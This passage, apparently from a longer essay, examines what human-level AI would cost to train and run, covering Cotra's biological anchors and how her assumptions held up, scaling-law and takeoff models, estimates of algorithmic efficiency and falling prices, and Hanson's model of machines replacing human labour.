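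A computer that can run a human-level system may be far too small to train one. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Estimating the brain's speed is therefore only the first step in estimating what a human-level system would cost to develop.

### Cotra's six anchors

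In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated the training compute for "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *Biological Anchors*, a blog post that explains her method, assumes such a system would have to be about as smart as a person. Cotra first asked how much computing the training would take with 2020 methods, and then how fast that amount would become affordable.

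She had six answers to the first question, which she called anchors. Three of them treat the system as a very large neural network and use the same formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

Cotra used 10^16 for the first term, ten times her estimate for the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. The number of lessons depends on how many parameters (values adjusted during training) the network has. She expected about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of connections in the brain.

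The middle term was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A "lesson" lasts as long as the system has to act before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. That takes about a second if the system is learning to predict the next word, but could take months if it is learning to plan a research project. With lessons of seconds or minutes, her median is 10^31 FLOP, which at 10^16 FLOP per second is about 30 million years of experience. With lessons of months or years, it is 10^38 FLOP.

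The lifetime anchor starts from one person's learning. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand because AI systems learn less efficiently. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. She then ruled out amounts that developers had already used without producing transformative AI, which raised the median to about 10^28 FLOP.

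Under the genome anchor, a system needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but each training example lasts years. The evolution anchor is the total computing done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each doing about as much computing as a tiny worm (10^4 FLOP/s), over 10^16 seconds, for a total of 10^41 FLOP.

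| Anchor | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Cotra's weight | Median FLOP in 2100, after better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 10^26 |
| Short lessons (seconds or minutes) | 10^31 | 20% | 3 × 10^29 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium lessons (hours or days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 3 × 10^31 |
| Long lessons (months or years) | 10^38 | 15% | 10^34 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 10^36 |
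| More than any of these | no figure | 10% | no figure |

The weights are Cotra's judgement of how likely each anchor is to be the right one, and she expected other people to choose differently.

### A price for each answer

An example with round numbers turns these amounts into dollars. Suppose a chip is rated at 10^15 FLOP/s, runs at 40% of that speed and rents for $2 an hour. In an hour it does

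10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP

so a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. The example is only an illustration, and it covers the final training run alone.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | One brain's computing up to age 32 |
| 5 × 10^26 | $0.7 billion | Grok 4 |
| 10^28 | $14 billion | Lifetime anchor |
| 10^29 | $140 billion | |
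| 10^30 | $1.4 trillion | |
| 10^31 | $14 trillion | Short lessons |
| 3 × 10^34 | $42,000 trillion | Medium lessons |

Each tenfold rise in the computing required makes the run ten times as expensive, and the step from 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP matters most. Cotra's spending cap of 1% of GDP is now about $300 billion for the United States, which would buy about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* reaches the same figure by a different method, estimating that a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme could complete a run of that size by the end of 2027. With today's methods and prices, a determined government could afford a run of 10^29 FLOP, but 10^30 would cost more than Cotra thought anyone would pay.

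The rental price is also unrealistic at the top of the table, because nobody could rent that many chips. Finishing 10^30 FLOP in nine months would take about 106 million chips, which would cost $4.2 trillion to buy at $40,000 each.

### How Cotra's assumptions turned out

By the table, Cotra's most likely anchor costs hundreds of times the world's yearly output. She still expected transformative AI around the 2050s, because she assumed that three things would improve for decades:

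- the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, until a dollar bought 10^24 FLOP;
- the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the amount would then double every two years up to the 1% cap;
- better algorithms would halve the FLOP needed every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit.

The forecast can now be compared with five years of results.

| | Cotra's forecast | What happened |
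|---|---|---|
| Most expensive run by the end of 2020 | $20 million | $4 million |
| Most expensive run by the end of 2021 | $80 million | $4 million |
| Most expensive run by 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | 10^18 (Grok 4) |
| Largest run in 2025 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 times | about 3 times |

*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* takes the early spending figures from her report. These were too high, and the 2025 figure was about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4. But a dollar also bought more than twice as much computing as she expected, so the two errors cancelled and her forecast for the size of the largest training run in 2025 was remarkably good.

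Her forecast for algorithms was much worse. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of the error in her dates to it. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the FLOP needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow test with a clear score. Frontier language models improved faster than the image networks had. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had also noted early on that she focused on how much computing was required and put little effort into how quickly it would become affordable.

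Effective compute combines the growth in computing with the gains from algorithms. Doubling a run's effective compute has the same effect as doubling its FLOP with the old methods. According to the retrospective, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra's assumptions implied about 3.6. *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), a reassessment of a later model, gives a factor of 12 a year. Both figures rely on measurements from Epoch AI, so they don't independently confirm each other.

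A threefold gain each year multiplies training efficiency by 243 in five years, against less than 4 at the yearly rate of 1.3 that the retrospective ascribes to Cotra. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, multiplied by 243, are equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP of 2020-style training. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor and about an eightieth of the median for short lessons. If effective compute kept growing 10.7 times a year, the largest run would pass the median for short lessons in mid-2027 and the median for medium lessons in late 2030. The retrospective recalculates the later model with the new rates and gets a similar date, 2030.

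The run of late 2030 would use about 4 × 10^29 ordinary FLOP. It would cost $570 billion at the example's rate, or about $100 billion if computing per dollar grew by a factor of 1.4 each year until then. If the whole development cost three to eleven times as much as the final run, as it did at the companies in the previous section, the total based on the $100 billion figure would be $300 billion to $1.1 trillion.

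The estimate holds only if algorithms keep improving at their recent pace until 2030, when they would be about 77,000 times as efficient as in 2020. Cotra thought they could improve by at most a factor of 1,000 on the medium anchor. At threefold a year, they would reach that limit around the end of 2026. If she was right, the requirement would stop falling at 3 × 10^31 FLOP, which costs $42 trillion today. With chips improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, that cost would take about fifteen years to fall below $300 billion. The evidence so far does not show where the limit is.

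The later decades of Cotra's forecast depend mostly on cheaper chips. At her final price of 10^24 FLOP per dollar, and with better algorithms, even the evolution anchor would cost only about $1 trillion. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that this reduced the whole model to little more than the assumption that hardware would keep improving. The objection is fair for the expensive anchors, which become affordable only if hardware prices fall by a factor of about two million. It matters less for the cheap ones, which faster algorithms might make affordable while hardware trends still hold.

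### Estimates from measured performance

Epoch AI's "direct approach" of 2023 leaves the brain out. It uses scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs that predict how well a model will guess the next word after a given amount of training. Even a perfect model would make some errors, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. The rest of the error is avoidable, and it gives the model away. An ideal judge who compares the model's text with human text gathers a little evidence from each word, so

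words needed to spot the model = evidence needed ÷ avoidable error per word

A model that can write a text as long as a scientific paper without anyone being able to tell it from human writing could presumably do the work of writing the paper. The researcher chooses a length, calculates how small the model's error must be, and uses the scaling law to estimate the training compute. This estimate is meant as an upper bound, because a system may be able to do a job without imitating people so exactly, and because real judges need more text than ideal ones to tell the difference.

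The method doesn't require guesses about neurons, but its results depend heavily on the length of text. In a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, avoidable error shrinks with roughly the 0.15 power of training compute. To go unnoticed for ten times as many words, a model needs a tenth of the error and therefore several million times the computing. In the price example, this raises the price from $1 billion to several thousand trillion dollars. Whether the test of human-level work is a page or a chapter therefore affects the estimate more than any uncertainty about chip prices.

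Tom Davidson's 2023 economic model relates an AI system's effective compute to the share of the economy's tasks it can automate. In the model, systems that can do some of the work speed up later progress by attracting investment and helping researchers design better chips and algorithms. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their value, and AI that can do all of them.

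Davidson estimated that automating 20% of tasks takes about a hundred times as much effective compute as automating 1%, and that automating 100% takes ten thousand times as much as automating 20%. In his original model, full automation requires 10^36 effective FLOP and arrives around 2040.

*Takeoff speeds update* keeps the millionfold gap but measures it from a different starting point. It assumes that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. It concludes that full automation needs 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. The lower requirement and the faster growth move the average date to about 2030, with scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035.

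The new requirement is 200,000 times the computing used by the systems of late 2024. If one of those systems cost $100 million to train, full automation with unchanged methods and chips would cost $20 trillion. Five years of algorithms improving 3 times a year would reduce this to about $80 billion, and cheaper chips would reduce it further to about $15 billion. These figures cover only the final training run. In a comment under the post, its author accepted that a run may take about 5% of a company's computing budget instead of half, in which case the model can't be used to show that the whole effort is affordable.

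The 2.5% starting share is also a judgement, with a stated range of 1% to 10%. Lowering it to 1% raises the requirement only from 2 × 10^32 to 5 × 10^32, which delays the date by a few months at recent rates of growth. The size of the gap matters more, because each extra factor of ten adds about a year. Davidson had to infer the gap from evidence such as how animals' behaviour changes with the size of their brains.

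### How close are current systems?

The computing bought so far has produced systems that can do many tasks which take a person hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about two working days.

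METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its test can no longer accurately measure the abilities of the best systems. A 50% success rate is also well below what an employer expects from a person, and METR's tasks come mainly from software and related fields.

How much longer the tasks would have to become is also a guess. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that AI Futures forecasters estimate AI would seriously speed up its own development once it could do tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, ten times METR's limit.

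The retrospective also uses task length to test Cotra's anchors, arguing that the short-lesson anchor must be wrong because systems have already mastered tasks that last seconds. But the length of a lesson in Cotra's anchors is the time trainers must wait for feedback, which can be much shorter than the tasks a trained system can do. Developers trained language models mostly to predict the next word, which is a very short lesson, and the models can now carry out work that takes hours. This supports Cotra's suggestion that skills learned in short lessons may carry over to long tasks, but only modestly, because recent systems have also been trained on longer problems.

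Evidence on AI research is harder to interpret. In a November 2024 METR test of research engineering, the best AI systems scored as well as human experts when both had about four hours, and cost about a tenth as much. With more time, the humans scored higher. *Takeoff speeds update* predicted that AI would be able to automate more than 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, more than 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027.

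Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. That doesn't mean AI does 90% of the research, because much of a researcher's work is deciding which experiment to run and what its result means. Researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed expected automation to come first through software engineering rather than new hypotheses, so AI's share of the code is probably higher than its share of the other work.

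People outside the companies can't yet relate these measures precisely to training compute, because the leading developers don't disclose it and some of the recent improvement came from letting models work on a problem for longer. Outsiders can see that systems do much more than they did in 2020, but can't calculate how many more FLOP it would take to reach human level.

### Is the brain a useful guide?

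A machine that thinks may have little in common with a brain, just as aeroplanes don't work like birds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the risks of AI, made a related objection to Cotra's method. He expected some new approach to make her calculations irrelevant, much as nobody could have bought an aeroplane at any price in 1900, but a modest sum was enough in 1920.

Carlsmith and Cotra both accepted that the brain doesn't reveal the minimum computing needed for human-level AI. It shows that a certain amount is enough for some kind of machine, but finding the software is a separate problem. Yudkowsky's new approach had not appeared when the retrospective came out in early 2026. Progress had come from larger runs and steady improvement in existing methods, as Cotra assumed, but it was fast enough that his expectation of earlier dates looked better than her forecast.

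Her choice of anchors mattered less than critics expected. According to the retrospective, the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and a forecast that uses only the medium-lesson anchor gives almost the same date. The update to Davidson's model, which doesn't need the brain to set its computing requirement, also gives a date of about 2030.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both results use Epoch AI's growth rates, which are so fast that a hundredfold error in the computing requirement moves the date by only two years. People who run such models can also adjust the uncertain inputs until the answer seems reasonable. The retrospective counts the corrected date's match with current opinion in the model's favour, but the date itself can be tested only by whether human-level AI arrives.

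### Could the requirement lie outside the range?

Current methods might not be enough, however much computing they use. Cotra gave this a 10% chance, thought 25% would be defensible, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century. She kept the figure low because AI had needed so little computing so far. Training AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP, which she estimated was less than animal brains performed in one second of evolution. If AI were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish.

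The evolution anchor is a less secure upper limit than this suggests. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that Cotra counted the computing done by animals' brains but not what it would take to simulate the world they lived in, which could be the larger part if that world had to be rich enough. A sceptic can therefore put the requirement above 10^41 without denying that evolution produced intelligence. The price of chips has little bearing on the separate scientific claim that current methods would fail at any scale.

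The requirement could also be far below what developers already use. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that the lifetime anchor deserves more weight, because a person learns from one lifetime of experience and a machine with a similar learning algorithm could do the same. In the price example, the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime cost $1.4 million.

Cotra gave three reasons to doubt this. Babies may start with knowledge built in by evolution, which a developer would have to find a way to supply. Human-made products also tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as their natural counterparts, by a measure she borrowed from the researcher Paul Christiano. That would raise the requirement to 10^27 to 10^29 FLOP, or $1.4 billion to $140 billion. Finally, if so little computing were enough, some well-funded company should have succeeded already.

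The last point has become stronger for current methods, since Grok 4 used about 500 times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime. It does little to weaken Byrnes's argument, which concerns an algorithm that nobody has yet found. If he is right, the cost of human-level AI lies in the research needed to find it, and many companies could afford the training run once they knew the algorithm.

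## How fast does a given level of ability get cheaper?

The record cost of training an AI system rises over time, while the cost of matching an earlier record-holder's abilities falls. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* describes both trends, which people often confuse. The falling cost helps predict how soon other companies can afford a system like last year's best, but it is less useful for predicting the cost of a system that nobody has built.

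Running costs follow the same pattern. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, or standard test, fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the price of running the newest frontier models on those tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, partly because reasoning models do better the more a user spends on running them, according to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

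### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing a method needs to reach a given level of ability. A method that gets the same result with half the FLOP is twice as efficient. The cleanest test would be to train models of the same size with old and new methods, but this would be very expensive at frontier size, so most estimates come from models that developers have already trained for other reasons.

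Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 that measured how well language models predict text. They started from a scaling law in which a model's error shrinks as it gets more parameters and more training data. They then added a yearly multiplier, so that a newer model counts as larger than an older one with the same number of parameters:

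effective size = actual size × e^(rate × years since a reference year)

The formula for data has the same form, with its own rate. Ho and colleagues chose the two rates that best matched the models' actual errors and combined them into one rate for computing. The FLOP needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew a little less than threefold a year. Their 95% range is 5 to 14 months, or a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, not the post-training methods that became so valuable in 2024.

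Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, included those methods by using benchmark scores. Models quickly reach the top of any one benchmark, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much ability extra computing buys and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes that share the same training recipe. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, and k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

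The range around that figure is 1 to 50, mainly because k is uncertain. The first two Llama families give gains of five and four times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twenty. The estimated gain is higher when computing explains less of the improvement in ability, because the rest is attributed to better methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The estimate of k depends on just twelve models, four from each family.

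### How much cheaper is catching up?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a third, much higher estimate in December 2025. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a quick analysis, estimates that the training compute needed to match an ability somebody has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

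For a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the author listed each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line through those models is the yearly gain in training efficiency for that score. Across all the scores, the median gain was 16 times a year. An average weighted toward the scores the author trusted most was 57 times a year, rounded to 60 in the title.

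The individual slopes in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* run from about 2 times a year to about 30,000. The highest starts with xAI's Grok 3, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less computing by Epoch AI's estimate, a difference too large to come from a week of new discoveries. The slope stays very steep without Grok 3, but the example shows how much one model trained with a lot of computing can affect the results. After weighing other research, the author settled on a gain of 20 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

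Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the sixfold estimate, objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Without them, the author got 16 and 44 times a year, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, but he agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. The author predicted that the computing needed to reach one particular score would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, while Shah predicted about 13-fold, a much smaller gap than the one between the published estimates.

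One check compares two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months after the first, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. At that pace, the training compute needed for a given level of ability would fall about 40-fold in a year. But the newer model costs more to run, because the price for each piece of text is similar and the model produces far more text before it answers. Some of the developer's savings on training were therefore offset by higher costs for users.

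### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. The threefold figure covers improvements in pre-training up to 2023. The sixfold figure also reflects post-training, but Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because the smaller model's total excludes the computing used for the stronger one. MIRI's estimate includes distilled models because a developer who is catching up can use whatever already exists.

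Both choices are reasonable for their purposes. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so a gain of three to six times a year is the better guide to its costs. For a follower, about 10 to 20 times a year seems more realistic. The paper that gives the sixfold estimate also reports a median of about 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 400, from a method close to MIRI's, but describes it as unreliable.

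Several features of MIRI's method probably push its result up. It always selects the model with the lowest training compute, so if Epoch AI has underestimated a model's compute, that model can set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200 times a year because of a few such errors. The method also scores each reasoning model at its highest setting, which is expensive to run, and generally leaves out the compute used in post-training.

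The lower estimates have problems too. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. Epoch AI also thinks most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a follower who has read about a new method may still need to make or buy the data.

### What happens to a $1 billion capability?

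Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on the computing for a final training run. The table shows what the same ability would cost later at three of these rates, if chip prices stayed the same. The last column shows the cost of the most expensive training run if it also started at $1 billion and kept growing by a factor of 3.5 each year.

| Years later | 3 times cheaper a year | 6 times cheaper a year | 16 times cheaper a year | Record cost |
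|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $167 million | $63 million | $3.5 billion |
| 2 | $111 million | $28 million | $3.9 million | $12 billion |
| 3 | $37 million | $4.6 million | $240,000 | $43 billion |
| 4 | $12 million | $770,000 | $15,000 | $150 billion |

A follower with $10 million to spend on computing would have to wait a little over four years at the threefold rate, about two and a half years at the sixfold rate and 20 months at the 16-fold rate. If computing per dollar also grew 1.4-fold a year, the longest wait would fall to a little over three years.

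The lower rows are less reliable, especially at the 16-fold rate, because most of the slopes used to estimate that rate cover less than a year. These rows also leave out staff and experiments, which don't get cheaper nearly as fast. Once the final run costs only a few million dollars, a follower will probably spend much more on the people who prepare it.

### What users pay

AI companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reached particular scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. For other scores, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. Epoch AI was less sure that the fastest declines would last, because they were so recent.

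The price per token can be misleading because newer models often use more tokens for the same question. Gundlach and colleagues instead calculated the price of completing the whole benchmark, multiplying each model's token prices by the tokens it used. This is partly why their estimate of 5 to 10 times a year is lower than Epoch AI's. They also had far more models per benchmark, and their data begin in April 2024, after some of the early price cuts. Their estimate for software engineering is weak because it comes from only 21 prices.

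Prices fell faster for higher scores. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effects of cheaper chips and stronger competition. They used only open models, which anyone can download and run, because competition leaves little room for a markup on them. After they adjusted for falling hardware prices, a gain of about three times a year remained. This matches the 2024 estimate for training, but the new figure is for the computing needed to run a model, so neither confirms the other.

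A September 2026 report by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI also counts tokens. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the report found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 could answer 81% of the science questions correctly at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well at $0.0004 per question.

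On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell 66% a quarter when the score was new and 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates would cut the cost about 75-fold and 5-fold. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but didn't test, that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors arrive. If they are right, part of the early fall reflects a shrinking profit margin rather than a model that became cheaper to run. The report's chart also shows costs falling by a factor of hundreds of thousands in five years, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the part before 2023 is an extrapolation.

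These studies follow the cheapest model that reaches each score, and few customers switch models often enough to save that much. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market instead. It matches 21,024 posted prices to a scale of ability and estimates how the price per token changed for models of equal ability. That price fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, a factor of only 1.7 a year, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%.

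Almost all of the fall came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price, and half of it came in two months. Existing models became only about 7% cheaper a year. Zhu found no clear fall from January to July 2026. But his index gives popular and unpopular models equal weight. For 56 models sold through one marketplace in 2025, a related index fell by a factor of about 7 a year with equal weights and about 21 when he weighted models by use. Customers on that marketplace may therefore have gained more than his main figure suggests.

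Employers care about the price of a completed task, and Zhu's data can't show whether that price is rising or falling. In November 2026 he withdrew the per-task result he had published in August. One version of his calculation now gives a fall of 38% a year, two others give rises of 36% and 120%, and the uncertainty range of each includes both a rise and a fall. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month, so he couldn't see whether a model's token use had changed.

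Zhu warns that his series can't test Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate either, because it includes only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs. He didn't find evidence that tasks got cheaper, but that doesn't show that they didn't. The best evidence that costs fell still comes from benchmarks, whose questions are much shorter and tidier than most paid work.

### How soon do followers arrive?

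How far open models trail closed ones gives a rough idea of how long a leader stays ahead. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson reported that open models were four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of about a year. The estimates may not use the same method, but they suggest that open models are catching up faster.

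Four months is too short for general progress in algorithms to lower the price much. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a follower would still need about 70% of the leader's training compute after four months, or about 40% if they became 16 times as efficient. A lag this short therefore suggests that followers spend heavily, learn directly from the leaders, or both. Some leaders may also take months to release a finished model, which would make the lag between release dates shorter than the real lag.

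Followers can use a leader's stronger model to produce training data, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with Claude. They may also hear how the leader reached a given level of ability, and even without details they know that it is achievable.

Although open models lag closed ones by four months on average, they may not be able to replace them in every job. In November 2025, many of the best low- and mid-priced options on the science questions were open models, but closed models still made the fewest errors.

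### Does the first system get cheaper too?

Better algorithms reduce the cost of building the first human-level system as well as the cost of copying it, but how fast they do so for such a large training run is unknown. The gains seem to depend on scale. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold for training runs of about 10^16 FLOP, less than hardware did. The gains were much larger at the scale of 2023's models. About 72% of those larger gains, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

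The smooth yearly rates above therefore average over a few large jumps. They are also based on the assumption that a new method saves the same proportion of computing in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that formulas without that assumption fitted the data almost as well. If new methods save proportionally more in large runs, the cost of a human-level system could fall faster than the usual estimates imply. But another jump as large as the transformer may not come for a long time.

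A developer also can't assume that algorithms will keep improving while everyone waits for a lower price. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's finding that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing to develop and test. If the leading companies stopped increasing their budgets, they might find fewer such advances.

The rates for catching up don't apply to the first system. Suppose human-level AI would need a $1 trillion training run with today's methods. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the cost would fall to $100 billion in about two years. At MIRI's rate of 60 times a year, the same drop would take seven months, but the first builder has no human-level model to learn from. Once somebody has spent the $100 billion, a follower might match the result a year later for about $6 billion, at a rate of 16 times a year.

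## Would human-level AI cost more to run than people cost to employ?

A company that has trained a human-level system, or copied someone else's, still has to pay for each hour of work the system does. Employers will compare that cost with a wage, and if the system costs more, they will keep hiring people.

### How a high price delays the change

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from the late 1990s, worked out what would happen if machines able to do human jobs started out expensive and became cheaper. He began with a standard model of economic growth:

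output = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents determine how much each input matters. Hanson extended the model by making labour the sum of human and machine workers, so a machine worker can replace a person, while an ordinary computer makes people more productive.

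Investors buy a machine worker only if it can earn its yearly cost, which in Hanson's model is

yearly cost = price × (interest rate + rate at which the price is falling)

A machine bought today loses value as newer ones get cheaper. Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. If the interest rate is 5%, a machine worker must earn about 40% of its price each year to cover interest and the loss in value. If a person earns $60,000 a year for the same work, the machine is worth buying once its price falls below $150,000.

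While machine workers are too expensive to be worth buying, wages rise with output per person. Once their price falls far enough, investors keep adding them until another one would earn no more than it costs. People who do the same work can't charge more than the machines cost, so wages fall about as fast as computer prices.

With inputs that Hanson considered conservative, the economy grows 4.3% a year before the change and 45% a year after it. The 45% figure depends on his assumption that investors can produce machine workers instantly and in any number, which real chip factories can't do.

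In a more realistic version, people have a larger advantage over computers in some jobs than in others. While computers are expensive, they take only the few jobs where they compare best with people. Because the jobs depend on one another, doing these better makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, and wages rise. As computers get cheaper they take more jobs, until too few human jobs are left for this benefit to outweigh the competition from computers.

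In Hanson's example, machines go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters in four years. The example ranks jobs by people's advantage over computers and assumes that this advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. It also assumes that computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year. Wages could still rise afterwards if customers insisted on human service in enough jobs.

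Hanson illustrated the same idea with rising water in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. Jobs are a landscape, with the ones people do best on high ground, and the water rises as machines get cheaper or smarter. If many jobs lie on a wide plateau, a small further fall in cost can let machines take them all over at once. He expected such a plateau if the first human-level machines were brain emulations, since they would have roughly human strengths and weaknesses. He thought the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars to build, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

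In the article's opening, Hanson expects a change more dramatic than the industrial revolution. On his blog, he called that opening a bit too bold, since his last draft had said only that such a change may come.

In this model, a high price delays the point at which machines can compete with workers, because wages rise while machine prices fall. AI Impacts' imaginary machine, which matches a person but costs $10 billion a year to run, would have to become about 170,000 times cheaper to compete with a $60,000 salary. That would take 35 years if its cost halved every two years, or about nine years at the combined rate for chips and algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues use. Machines would remain too expensive only if their price stopped falling before it reached the wage. Hanson assumed a steady fall without arguing that it must continue. His two-year halving time has held up well so far,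 since it matches the 1.4-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar that Gundlach and colleagues report.

### Will it be cheap enough by 2043?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that running costs will fall but give them only a 16% chance of dropping below $25 an hour by 2043, even if the earlier steps in their forecast succeed.

Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power give one way to judge the 16%. The table uses the same example chip as before, which runs at 40% of 10^15 FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour.

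| Computing needed to match a person (FLOP/s) | Place in Carlsmith's estimates | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of his main range | $0.05 |
| 10^15 | More likely than not to be enough | $5 |
| 10^17 | High end of his main range | $500 |
| 10^21 | Less than a 10% chance of needing more | $5 million |

Today $25 buys an hour of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. If computing per dollar keeps growing 1.4-fold a year until 2043, it will buy about 1.5 × 10^18. At those prices, a 16% chance of running a human-level system for $25 an hour or less implies an 84% chance that the system will need more than 10^18 FLOP/s. That is a thousand times the amount Carlsmith thought would probably be enough.

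The requirement may be high, since the first human-level systems could be much less efficient than the brain and Carlsmith's figures leave out limits on memory and data movement. Improvements in chips may also slow. But 16% is hard to reconcile with his estimates unless at least one of these problems is severe.

Machines would also become cheaper than people in some jobs before others, so a single cost threshold leaves out much of the transition. At $100 an hour, a machine would be too expensive for most office work but cheaper than many lawyers, surgeons and senior engineers. Its owners could start with those jobs and use the income to improve it, as in Hanson's picture of rising water.

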